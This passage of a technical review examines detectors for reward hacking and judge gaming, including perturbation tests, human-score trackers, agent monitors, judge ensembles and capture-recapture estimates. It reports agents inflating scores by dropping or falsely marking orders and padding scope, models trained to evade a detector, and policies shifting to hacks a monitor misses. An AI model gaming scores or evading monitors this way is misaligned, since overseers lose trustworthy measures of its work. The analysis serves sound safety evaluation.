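A new kind of change can help catch the errors in which one number is ten times too large. If the cost of a van is ten times too large, raising that cost still raises the total, so tests that change only one number usually miss the error. Li and Hai also swap all the numbers for two items that play the same role, such as vans and trucks. If the equations are correct, the swap only relabels the vehicles and leaves the best total unchanged, but with the error the best total usually changes. Nearly all of the 38.8%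 came from this swap.

The tests caught 42.9% of missing constraints when their expectations came from a correct outline of the problem. When the expectations came from the generated equations, the tests caught none of the 846, because any constraint missing from the equations was also missing from the expectations.

### From a list of changes to labelled cases

Few detectors allow proofs like these, so an evaluator usually has to measure the gaps. A stable-exploit analysis has five steps:

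1. List everything that the detector varies or checks. EST varies an answer's layout and wording.
2. Look for ways to gain marks that none of these changes would remove. An invented citation stays in the answer whatever the layout.
3. Build cases of each kind, and have people confirm that the score is high and the quality low.
4. Run the detector and report its recall separately for each kind.
5. Run it on honest outputs that resemble each exploit, such as answers with real citations.

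Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test of hate speech detectors that is still a good model for these steps. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who work for organisations that deal with online hate, which gave them 59 things to test. They kept 29, leaving out topics such as humour where people disagree about the right answer. Of these tests, 18 use hateful text and 11 use harmless text that closely resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

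Five trained annotators then labelled each of the 3,901 cases. At least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases, and Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with any cases from the same templates. Google's Perspective, one of the programs they tested, recognised every direct threat but correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless negated sentences, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. A single average over all the cases would not have shown this difference.

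The fifth step matters because a detector can get high recall by flagging nearly everything. Li and Hai compared their tests with a simpler one, which cuts a resource to a thousandth of its original amount and flags the equations if the result changes by less than 5%. The simpler test caught 86.8% of missing constraints, twice as many as their own tests caught. It also flagged 54.9% of the correct sets of equations, because cutting a resource that isn't the limiting one doesn't change the result.

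TRACE, the benchmark of coding sessions by Deshpande and colleagues, includes look-alikes of this kind. Claude wrote many of the honest sessions by taking a type of exploit and producing a session without it. For each type, the benchmark reports a *match rate*, which is how often a monitor that has correctly flagged a session also names the right type of exploit. Match rates were 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical exploits and 0 to 0.4 for those that depend on the purpose of the work. They don't measure recall, so a monitor that missed nearly every leaked answer could still have a high match rate for leaks if it correctly named the few it caught. About 39% of the instances also involve more than one type, so a monitor may flag a session because of one exploit and miss the other.

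Good results on a full set of cases rule out only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which introduces training data for hate-speech detection, describes the *HateCheck* test as having only "negative predictive power" for this reason. It also warns that the test may not be fully independent of the training data, because some of the examples exploit similar weaknesses. A developer who uses stable exploits to improve a detector therefore needs new ones to retest it.

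### Three exploits that EST should miss

Akter and colleagues analyzed EST in this way. They constructed 150 cases of each of three kinds of exploit that should survive changes of layout: confident hallucination, where an answer presents something false as certain; sycophantic agreement, where it agrees with the user regardless of the facts; and citation fabrication. Three people checked the cases. Akter and colleagues also tested the tracker that compares judge scores with human scores.

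| Type of gaming | Caught by EST | Caught by the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident hallucination | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Citation fabrication | 18.3% | 71.4% |

EST caught most format exploits and few of the others, as its design would suggest, so its overall recall depends on the proportion of each. If nine tenths of all exploits depended on format and the rest were like these, EST would catch about 70% of them. If only half depended on format, it would catch about 46%. The differences between the three stable kinds could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

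Even 12% to 18% may overstate EST's ability to detect these exploits. When an exploit is perfectly stable, both of EST's sensitivities are close to zero, so the statistic G is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and random variation in the judge's grades can push it above the threshold. EST also flags about 6% of legitimate outputs, so it would probably flag some of these exploits by accident. One could estimate how many by running EST on honest outputs that resemble the exploits, such as confident true statements, agreement with a user who is right, and citations of real papers. Akter and colleagues report no results for such outputs. On their closest control, a set of genuine quality improvements, EST had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, which they don't break down by type.

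The tracker's figures are harder to interpret because the 450 hand-built cases have no checkpoints to compare. If Akter and colleagues mixed these cases into real batches of outputs, the fall would depend on how many they added, which the paper does not report.

The paper argues that a stable exploit necessarily separates the judge's scores from true quality, so the tracker catches it. But format exploits also raise the score without raising quality, and the tracker caught only 48.2% of them. One possible reason is that the constructed answers were worse, with a wider gap between score and quality.

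The tracker also relies on people noticing the problem. A rater who doesn't look up the references may give full marks to an answer with invented ones, and a user may prefer an answer that agrees with them. Human and judge scores would then rise together, so the tracker would find nothing. Akter and colleagues define true quality as human preference, so under their definition, sycophancy that people prefer would not count as gaming.

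Some of the numbers are also puzzling. None of the six percentages for stable exploits corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 150 (14.2%, for example, would be 21.3 cases), though they may be averages over several runs. EST's recall on format exploits is 76.4% here but 72.1% elsewhere in the paper. These inconsistencies are far too small to explain the gap between 76% and 12–18%, and the gap is expected from EST's design. The finding that EST misses most stable exploits is therefore much better supported than the claim that the tracker catches them, or that the full ensemble catches 71% to 75%.

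### Constructed exploits and trained ones

The researchers constructed these cases instead of finding them in a training run, so the results cover only the three types they thought of and do not show that a policy would learn any of them. A false statement in an answer is a sign of gaming only if training has favoured such statements because the judge rewards them.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether models could find stable exploits themselves. They fine-tuned models with a description of EST and instructed them to keep gaming the judge in ways that would survive its changes. EST still flagged 68.7% of the gaming, compared with 78.6% normally, but its false-positive rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. The models mostly failed to do what the researchers had done by hand, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw in a judge matters only if the policy produces outputs that exploit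 it. Longer training against the detector might give a different result.

Another option is to plant a flaw and let training produce examples of a model exploiting it, as Wang and colleagues do with CHERRL. This still covers only the flaws that someone thought to plant, and it doesn't always produce examples, since the policy never exploited two of the eight planted biases.

CHERRL also produced an exploit that may have survived a change of judge. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on instruction-following tasks with a judge deliberately biased to reward self-praise. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the policy's score fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, while a policy trained without that bias reached 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers to general requests, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other one 8.5. A team that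 tested only on Arena-Hard would have preferred the self-praising policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happens to reward the same patterns. The difference is only two points, though, and could be chance.

### Telling exploits from honest failures

In November 2026, Kezendirane published a similar analysis for monitors. A monitor reads a record and usually changes nothing, so the list to examine is the one its prompt or rules give of actions that count as gaming. Kezendirane also addresses how to label a case when gaming and honest mistakes can both leave the score too high, a problem that Akter and colleagues leave open.

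The agents in the study had to match orders with delivery records, note how much of each order had arrived, cite the evidence and submit a report. Four orders were required, or three in one set of runs, and two were irrelevant. The score visible to the agent was the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. The agent could raise this score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the report or by marking an order complete without handling it.

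Kezendirane's labels come from a program that repeats each run's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checks that every result matches. The program notes each use of the two loopholes, then repairs the final state by restoring the removed orders or clearing the unsupported marks, and recalculates the score. If the score drops, the loophole had inflated it. The table shows three scripted runs with six required orders.

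| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled all six orders but made mistakes in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Handled three, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Handled three and removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score and the true progress are the same in all three runs, so comparing them can't identify the honest one. Repairing the loopholes identifies it, because the honest run used neither loophole and its score does not change.

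The main data came from 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, which was not told to cheat. It tried a loophole in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane excluded the other two. The monitors received the task, the full record of actions and a list of what each action changed. One prompt defined gaming as only the two known actions. A broader prompt defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress, and gave the two actions as examples.

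| Monitor | Prompt | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broader | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Broader | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUROC figures compare the attempts with the 29 honest failures in which the score was higher than the true progress. Depending on the prompt, Llama either missed most exploits or flagged most failures. Gemini did better with either prompt and met the standard that Kezendirane set before collecting the data. But there were only 14 attempts, and the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93.

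More evidence did not always help. Without the list of what each action had changed, Llama with the narrower prompt flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20, and Gemini with the broader prompt caught 11 attempts instead of 9.

The two rules check for almost exactly the actions that define an attempt in the labels, so their perfect recall is expected. It still shows that an evaluator who knows a loophole can check for it without a language model. However, future models may find exploits that do not trigger the rules, a limit Thaman also acknowledges for the Reward Hacking Benchmark.

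A second set of runs, by a smaller agent, contained many more honest successes. With the narrower prompt, Llama flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's true progress, because it had done work without marking it complete, so inflated scores did not cause Llama's false alarms on them. Llama seems to flag ordinary work often, and slightly more often when something has gone wrong.

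### An exploit that no prompt mentions

The stable exploit in this study is *scope padding*. Suppose an agent has finished two of its four required orders, for a score of 50%. It adds the two irrelevant orders to its report and completes them. Four of six orders are now complete, so the score rises to 67%, although the agent has made no further progress on the task. Neither the two rules nor the two prompts name this action, but the broader prompt's definition covers it.

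Kezendirane scripted five padded runs, and Gemini flagged none of them with either prompt. With only five runs, its true recall could have been as high as 43%, so Kezendirane repeated the test with 25 new padded runs and 25 honest ones. In the honest runs, the agent got two of its four orders wrong.

| Monitor | Padded runs flagged, of 25 | Honest runs flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, broader prompt, record of actions | 0 | 7 |
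| Llama, record of actions | 25 | 0 |
| Llama, record of actions and list of changes | 25 | 15 |
| Two fixed rules | 0 | 0 |

Gemini again flagged no padded run with any prompt or set of evidence, which puts its recall on this exploit below about 13%. In 16 of its 20 judgements on the first five runs, it correctly described the agent completing orders outside the task, but then classified the run as unfinished work. It did not connect the extra orders with the higher score. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the suspicious action, but has not tested this.

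With only the record of actions, Llama separated the two groups perfectly, which makes it look like the better monitor here, but all 25 of its explanations in that test were false. They described the agent as removing required orders, when it had added irrelevant ones. Llama was probably reacting to any change in the list of orders. The honest runs do not test this because, as described, they involve only wrong entries. A better look-alike would be an agent that changes the list for a good reason, such as correcting an order it had added by mistake. A reviewer reading Llama's alarms would also look for removals and find none, and might then dismiss a correct flag.

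Gemini's verdict has some basis, since the agent did real work on the extra orders and the labels don't show whether it meant to raise the score or had misunderstood the task. The scripted runs all follow the same pattern. Gemini also ran with minimal reasoning, so a current model that reasons at length might do better.

Agents also tried padding without being prompted in 11 of the runs in the two main sets, and it raised the score in one of those runs. Kezendirane could label these runs only because the replay had a third repair, which removes irrelevant orders from the report. With only the first two repairs, the score in a padded run would not have changed, and the program would have recorded an honest failure.

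## Combining detectors that fail in different places

An exploit that one detector misses may trigger another. For example, EST misses most invented citations, but a person who looks up the references will find them. How much a second detector helps depends on which exploits it misses and on how the evaluator combines the two.

### Any, all or a vote

An evaluator can flag an output if any detector fires, or only if all of them do. Suppose each detector catches 70% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate outputs, and their errors are independent. With two detectors, the "any" rule wrongly flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of legitimate outputs, and the "all" rule wrongly flags 0.05² = 0.25%. The table adds a majority vote of three detectors and gives precision when 1% of outputs are exploits.

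| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Any of two | 91% | 9.75% | 9% |
| All of two | 49% | 0.25% | 66% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 0.7% | 52% |

The high precision of the "all" rule depends on the detectors' false alarms being independent. Two detectors that both react to heavy formatting tend to flag the same well-formatted honest answers. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, both would fire on 1.7% of legitimate outputs, and precision would fall from 66% to 23%.

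Both rules also throw away information, because they treat a narrow pass and a clear pass alike. Scores from different detectors are hard to compare directly, however. EST produces a ratio and the tracker a drop in correlation. *Platt scaling* turns each score s into a probability,

P(exploit) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)),

with a and b chosen to fit a set of labelled outputs. Akter and colleagues scale the scores of their three detectors (EST, the tracker and the reasoning detector) in this way and then take a vote.

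A vote can overrule a detector that is right. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.15. Their average is 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 lets the output pass. If the detectors' errors are independent, it is better to multiply the evidence. The evaluator turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and calculates

combined odds = base odds × (odds₁ / base odds) × (odds₂ / base odds) × (odds₃ / base odds).

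If 17% of the labelled outputs were exploits, about the average in Akter and colleagues' experiments, the combined probability is 90%. If 1% were exploits, the same evidence would give 30%, so an evaluator who calibrates on outputs with many exploits has to correct for the difference in base rate before using the result elsewhere.

Akter and colleagues' probabilities may not be well calibrated. They report a Brier score of 0.18, where the score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and lower is better. But if 17% of outputs are gaming, predicting 17% for every output would score 0.14. The detectors' probabilities would beat a constant guess like this only if gaming made up more than about 24% of the outputs in that test.

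Counting detectors' votes can be circular and can miss real hacking. In their reinforcement learning study, Shihab and colleagues counted each of 13,091 episodes without expert labels as hacking if at least three of six detectors fired. They acknowledge that this is circular, since the labels come from the detectors, and they use these episodes only for exploratory analysis. Akter and colleagues later reviewed 50 episodes in which only one or two detectors had fired. They classed 24% as noise, 44% as mixtures of several kinds of hacking and 32% as new kinds, such as losing early on purpose to mislead an opponent. The three-vote rule would have dismissed all 50, although about three quarters seem to have been real hacking.

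### Why separate detectors miss the same cases

Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to protect aircraft and reactors from bugs. They had separate teams write several versions of a program and ran the versions together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even if the teams work independently, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand should be expected to fail together on more than one in a million, the rate given by multiplying their failure rates.

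Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is what independent failures would give. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

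*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest has a 0.1 to 0.7 chance of making a randomly chosen program fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Once one program has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the other fails 64% of the time.

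Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were worse than some single versions.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams write using different methods, A and B. The formula becomes

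P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

For detectors, x is an exploit and θ_A(x) is the chance that detector A misses it. If two monitors look for the same signs in the same transcript, their miss probabilities will probably have a positive covariance. A negative covariance is more likely between a detector that examines layout and one that compares scores with human ratings. But a low covariance is not enough. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method can be very different from the first and still be so unreliable that two versions from the better method would work better.

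Differences between detectors can even harm a majority vote. If there are three equally common kinds of exploit and each of three detectors catches only its own kind, a majority vote catches nothing, because no exploit triggers two detectors. Three copies of the same detector would catch a third of the exploits. The "any" rule catches all of them, so it works best for specialised detectors, but it produces nearly as many false alarms as the detectors' individual totals added together.

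### EST and the tracker together

The formula can show how much combining EST and the tracker should improve detection of the four types of exploit that Akter and colleagues tested. In each row of the table, the expected joint misses are the product of the two detectors' miss rates, which assumes that the detectors miss independently within each type.

| Type of exploit | Missed by EST | Missed by the tracker | Expected joint misses | Missed by the full ensemble |
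|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 23.6% | 51.8% | 12.2% | 20.9% |
| Confident hallucination | 85.8% | 30.2% | 25.9% | 27.7% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 88.3% | 32.9% | 29.1% | 29.2% |
| Citation fabrication | 81.7% | 28.6% | 23.4% | 25.4% |
| Average | 69.9% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 25.8% |

Akter and colleagues describe the two detectors' failures as anti-correlated. Across the four types they are, since the tracker does worst on format exploits, where EST does best. With equal weights, the covariance is about −0.024, so the expected share of exploits that both miss is

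0.699 × 0.359 − 0.024 ≈ 22.6%.

Without the covariance it would be 25.1%. The reduction is only about 2.4 percentage points because the tracker's miss rate does not vary much between types. The equal weights are arbitrary. The reduction would be about 3 points if format exploits made up half of the total, and it would shrink towards zero if nearly all exploits were of one kind. EST's three high miss rates are so similar that the comparison is effectively between format exploits and everything else.

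The calculation says nothing about whether the detectors miss the same exploits within a type. They might both overlook the most plausible fake citations, for example. The full formula therefore has three terms:

joint misses = product of average miss rates + covariance between types + average covariance within types.

To estimate the last term, one needs to know which detectors fired on each exploit, and Akter and colleagues report only the totals.

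Their ensemble caught 79.1%, 72.3%, 70.8% and 74.6% of the four types, an average of 74.2%. It missed 25.8%, slightly more than two independent detectors would under the "any" rule. If the ensemble had flagged whatever EST or the tracker flagged, this higher miss rate would mean that the two tend to miss the same exploits within each type, especially format exploits. But the reasoning detector may have caught some exploits that both of the others missed, and the vote may have overruled a detector that was right. The results suggest that the two detectors complement each other across types of exploit, but do not show that their misses are anti-correlated within a type.

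Akter and colleagues also removed one detector at a time and tested the rest on the 1,200 labelled response pairs from their training runs. The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from the other figures, using a gaming rate of 17.1%.

| Detectors in use | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 | 6.1% |
| Without EST | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 | 6.8% |
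| Without the tracker | 69.2% | 72.1% | 0.706 | 6.6% |
| Without the reasoning detector | 70.1% | 72.8% | 0.714 | 6.4% |

Under the "any" rule, adding a detector cannot reduce the number of false alarms. Here, adding each detector seems to reduce it, so the vote probably suppresses some flags that only one detector raises.

About 205 of the 1,200 cases were gaming. By these figures, the system missed roughly nine more of them without EST, six more without the tracker and five more without the reasoning detector. On gaming that arose in training, the remaining detectors caught most of what the removed one would have found. The paper's main text gives larger drops in F1 for the tracker and the reasoning detector, 4.2 and 3.1 points, but its tables support only 2.8 and 2.0.

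The six detectors for reinforcement learning overlap too. Removing either of the two most useful ones lowered F1 from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowered it by at most 1.3 points. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.808 for the ensemble, but this is exactly the average of the six detectors' separate AUROCs. It may have been calculated that way instead of measured on the combined score, so it is poor evidence that combining the detectors improves their ranking of episodes.

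Akter and colleagues argue that an ensemble is harder to evade, because a model that avoids one detector often triggers another. When models tried to evade EST alone, precision was 65.9% and recall 68.7%. For the full ensemble plus a judge with a hardened prompt, the figures were 78.1% and 74.3%. That precision is higher than the 74.2% they report without evasion, but the tests differ. The test without evasion had no hardened judge, and its figures imply that about 16% of outputs were gaming, compared with 25% in the evasion test. The paper also describes the experiment in two ways, once as models evading the whole ensemble and once as models evading EST while the whole ensemble was running. If the second description is correct, the result does not show how well the ensemble would detect gaming by a model trying to evade all of it.

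### Judges that make the same mistakes

EST and the tracker at least use different evidence. A cheaper approach is to have several language models judge the same output, in the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is probably because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, but the shared errors would still mislead a panel of judges.

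Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct.

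Newer work measures what this does to a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

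k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which comes to 2.18 for this panel. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

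However, Kohli identified the best judge in hindsight, and different judges came first on different datasets, so a team without labels would not know which one to trust. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Choosing judges from different model families may help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims. With one kind of *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower in the different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another kind of probe, it was slightly higher in those pairs,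 at 8.9% against 8.4%.

The reason lies in the formula for two detectors with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of false claims, lowering their error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces joint errors to 4.2%. A more accurate second judge can therefore reduce joint errors more than a less similar one, even if it shares a larger proportion of its mistakes with the first.

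These three studies concern factual and logical errors, but the same reasoning applies when judges share a preference for certain formatting. The five judges that Soumik tested chose markdown over equivalent prose 79% of the time on average, while people chose it 57% of the time. If the judges chose independently on each pair, a majority would choose markdown about 95% of the time. Voting makes a panel's choices more consistent than those of its individual members, so it strengthens a bias that most of them share.

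### Ensembles of reward models

Before developers had panels of language-model judges, they tried something similar in training. They trained several reward models and gave the policy the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Using the lowest score works like an "all" rule, because an answer earns a high reward only if every model rates it highly.

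*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises the results of that work. (Shihab is also one of EST's developers.) Ensembles often reduced reward hacking, especially when their members differed before reward-model training began. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that all members shared some errors, which policies could still exploit.

Afrin and Shihab explain why with a simple model. Suppose judge j gives an answer the score

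r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and u_j is judge j's own error. Averaging J judges shrinks the variance of the individual errors to Var(u)/J but leaves c unchanged. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same limit for committees of evaluators, where averaging removes random noise but not a common bias.

Disagreement between judges does not reveal the shared error either. If every judge adds a point for bold headings, their scores agree perfectly and are all a point too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate q from c, because adding any amount to q and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged. This may partly explain why disagreement between judges reached an F1 of only 0.66 in Akter and colleagues' tests.

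An evaluator therefore needs an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge is not ideal, because its random errors appear in every comparison with the panel and so look like an error that the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge from outside the panel. The evaluator calculates the panel's errors against each measure separately and takes the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the measures' own noise on average.

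Errors that judges share matter more when their scores are used to select an output. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good drafts, and each judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A single judge will overrate the winner by about 2.5 points on average. Averaging the scores of nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 reduces this to about 1.7 points, and averaging an unlimited number of such judges reduces it only to about 1.6. Reward-model ensembles have likewise reduced the problem without eliminating it.

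### Estimating what every detector missed

In the *EvilGenie* study, reviewers mainly read the programs that a detector had flagged, so they were unlikely to find a hack that every detector missed. *Capture-recapture*, a method biologists developed to count animals, can estimate how many such hacks there are. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

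With detectors, confirmed flags take the place of catches. Suppose detector A finds 60 exploits, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. A found 30 of B's 50, which suggests a recall of 60%, so the total should be about 60 / 0.6 = 100. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different exploits, so about 20 remain undetected. Reviewers have to remove false alarms first, because these rarely appear in both sets and would raise the estimate.

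The method assumes that B is equally likely to catch an exploit whether or not A catches it. Shared blind spots break this assumption, and the error can be large. For example, suppose two monitors each catch 60% of 1,000 exploits.

| Correlation between the monitors | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 840 | 1,000 | 160 | 160 |
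| 0.4 | 456 | 744 | 789 | 45 | 256 |

With a correlation of 0.4, close to the one between Kohli's judges, the evaluator would conclude that only 45 exploits remained when the true number was 256. The monitors overlap more because they catch the same easy cases, and this overlap raises the formula's estimate of recall.

Detectors with complementary strengths cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the number of missed exploits. Suppose there are 250 exploits of each of the four types that Akter and colleagues tested, and EST and the tracker miss exploits independently within each type. EST would find about 302 exploits, the tracker 641 and both 169. The estimated total would be about 1,143, which implies 369 missed exploits instead of the actual 226. An evaluator can correct this by estimating each type separately, if the detectors are independent within types.

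A third detector lets us estimate the dependence between each pair, but only by assuming that the three have no further dependence beyond the pairwise ones. That is a strong assumption. If three detectors each miss half of all exploits and every pair is independent, the share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to 25%.

Combining detectors doesn't help with an exploit that none of them can detect. In the fishing example, a kind of fish that never enters a net would appear in neither catch. Similarly, Kezendirane's fixed rules and the Gemini monitor both missed every run with scope padding. If the first example included 50 more exploits that neither detector could catch, the three counts would not change, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150.

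Gorbett and colleagues avoid assuming that models' errors are independent by looking for contradictions. They give two models a pair of claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and researchers can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs with this result is a lower bound on the models' shared errors.

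The bound can be far too low. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the bound misses the error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for some models' tendency to answer yes, the bound captured between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. For probes it captured between 5% and 77%, because a classifier trained on both claims of each pair seldom gives contradictory answers.

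## What happens when detectors are used to correct training

A developer who finds that a policy is gaming its judge will usually want to change the training, and a detector can trigger that change automatically. Akter and colleagues tested a loop that samples a batch of outputs at each checkpoint and runs their detectors on it. If the detectors flag more than 10% of the batch, the loop applies an intervention before training continues.

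They tried three interventions. A *format penalty* cuts the scores of flagged outputs by 20%. *Judge randomisation* varies the judge so that the policy cannot adapt to one judge's biases. *Data filtering* removes flagged outputs from the training data. EST helps to choose between them because it shows whether an answer's score depends on its layout, and the format penalty is meant for answers whose score does.

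A 10% trigger is reasonable given the detectors' error rates. With 75% recall and a 6% false-positive rate, they would flag about 6% of outputs from a policy that never gamed its judge. They would flag 10% once about 6% of outputs were exploits, which is well below the 17% average in the uncorrected runs.

### Better answers, but a missing control

Akter and colleagues measured the result by how often people preferred the policy's outputs and by how strongly the judge's scores correlated with human scores.

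| Training | Human win-rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1% | 0.61 |
| Extra compute, no detector | 54.2% | 0.65 |
| Extra filtering, no detector | 53.8% | 0.63 |
| Data filtering only | 56.3% | 0.75 |
| Judge randomisation only | 58.7% | 0.79 |
| Format penalty only | 60.4% | 0.82 |
| All three | 60.4% | 0.82 |
| All except the format penalty | 57.2% | 0.76 |
| All except judge randomisation | 57.6% | 0.78 |
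| All except data filtering | 60.0% | 0.81 |

The win-rate, which came from human judgements, rose by 8.3 points, so the gain cannot come merely from outputs that look better to the detectors. Controls that used extra compute or filtering without a detector achieved at most a quarter of that gain. But no control applied the format penalty or judge randomisation without a detector, so the experiment does not show that waiting for a detector's flags works better than randomising the judge from the first step or penalising heavy formatting in every answer.

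The results for data filtering are also inconsistent. The format penalty reached 60.4% alone but only 57.6% with filtering, so filtering seems to have done harm there. Yet leaving filtering out of the full set of interventions made the result slightly worse. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. If each row were based on 300 comparisons, for example, the difference between two rows would have a standard error of about 4 points. The overall gain would then be about two standard errors, and the ranking of the interventions would mean little.

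### When flags become part of the reward

A detector that only measures gaming has no effect on what the policy learns. Once its flags lower the reward, exploits it misses receive more reward than those it catches, so training makes the missed ones more common.

Suppose two exploits each raise a score by 2 points, and each flag subtracts 3 points. The detector flags exploit A 90% of the time and exploit B 10% of the time. On average, A changes the score by 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 points and B changes it by 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7 points. If A makes up nine tenths of the exploits at the start, the detector's recall is 82%. After training has eliminated A, the same detector's recall is 10%. It also raises fewer flags, so the training appears to have worked.

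Two experiments with the same number puzzle show how much the effect of a penalty depends on which hacks the detector misses. The policy has to fill in a formula and return it together with the test that checks it. Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacking using the true status of each attempt, which kept hacking below 20% while preserving honest performance. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a monitor that recognised only one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. When flagged attempts were penalised, the policy completely stopped replacing the test. Instead, the share of attempts in which it removed the rule that each number may be used only once rose from 1.6% before reinforcement learning to about 26%. A developer who relied on this monitor would have concluded that the policy no longer hacked.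 Penalties of other sizes gave similar results.

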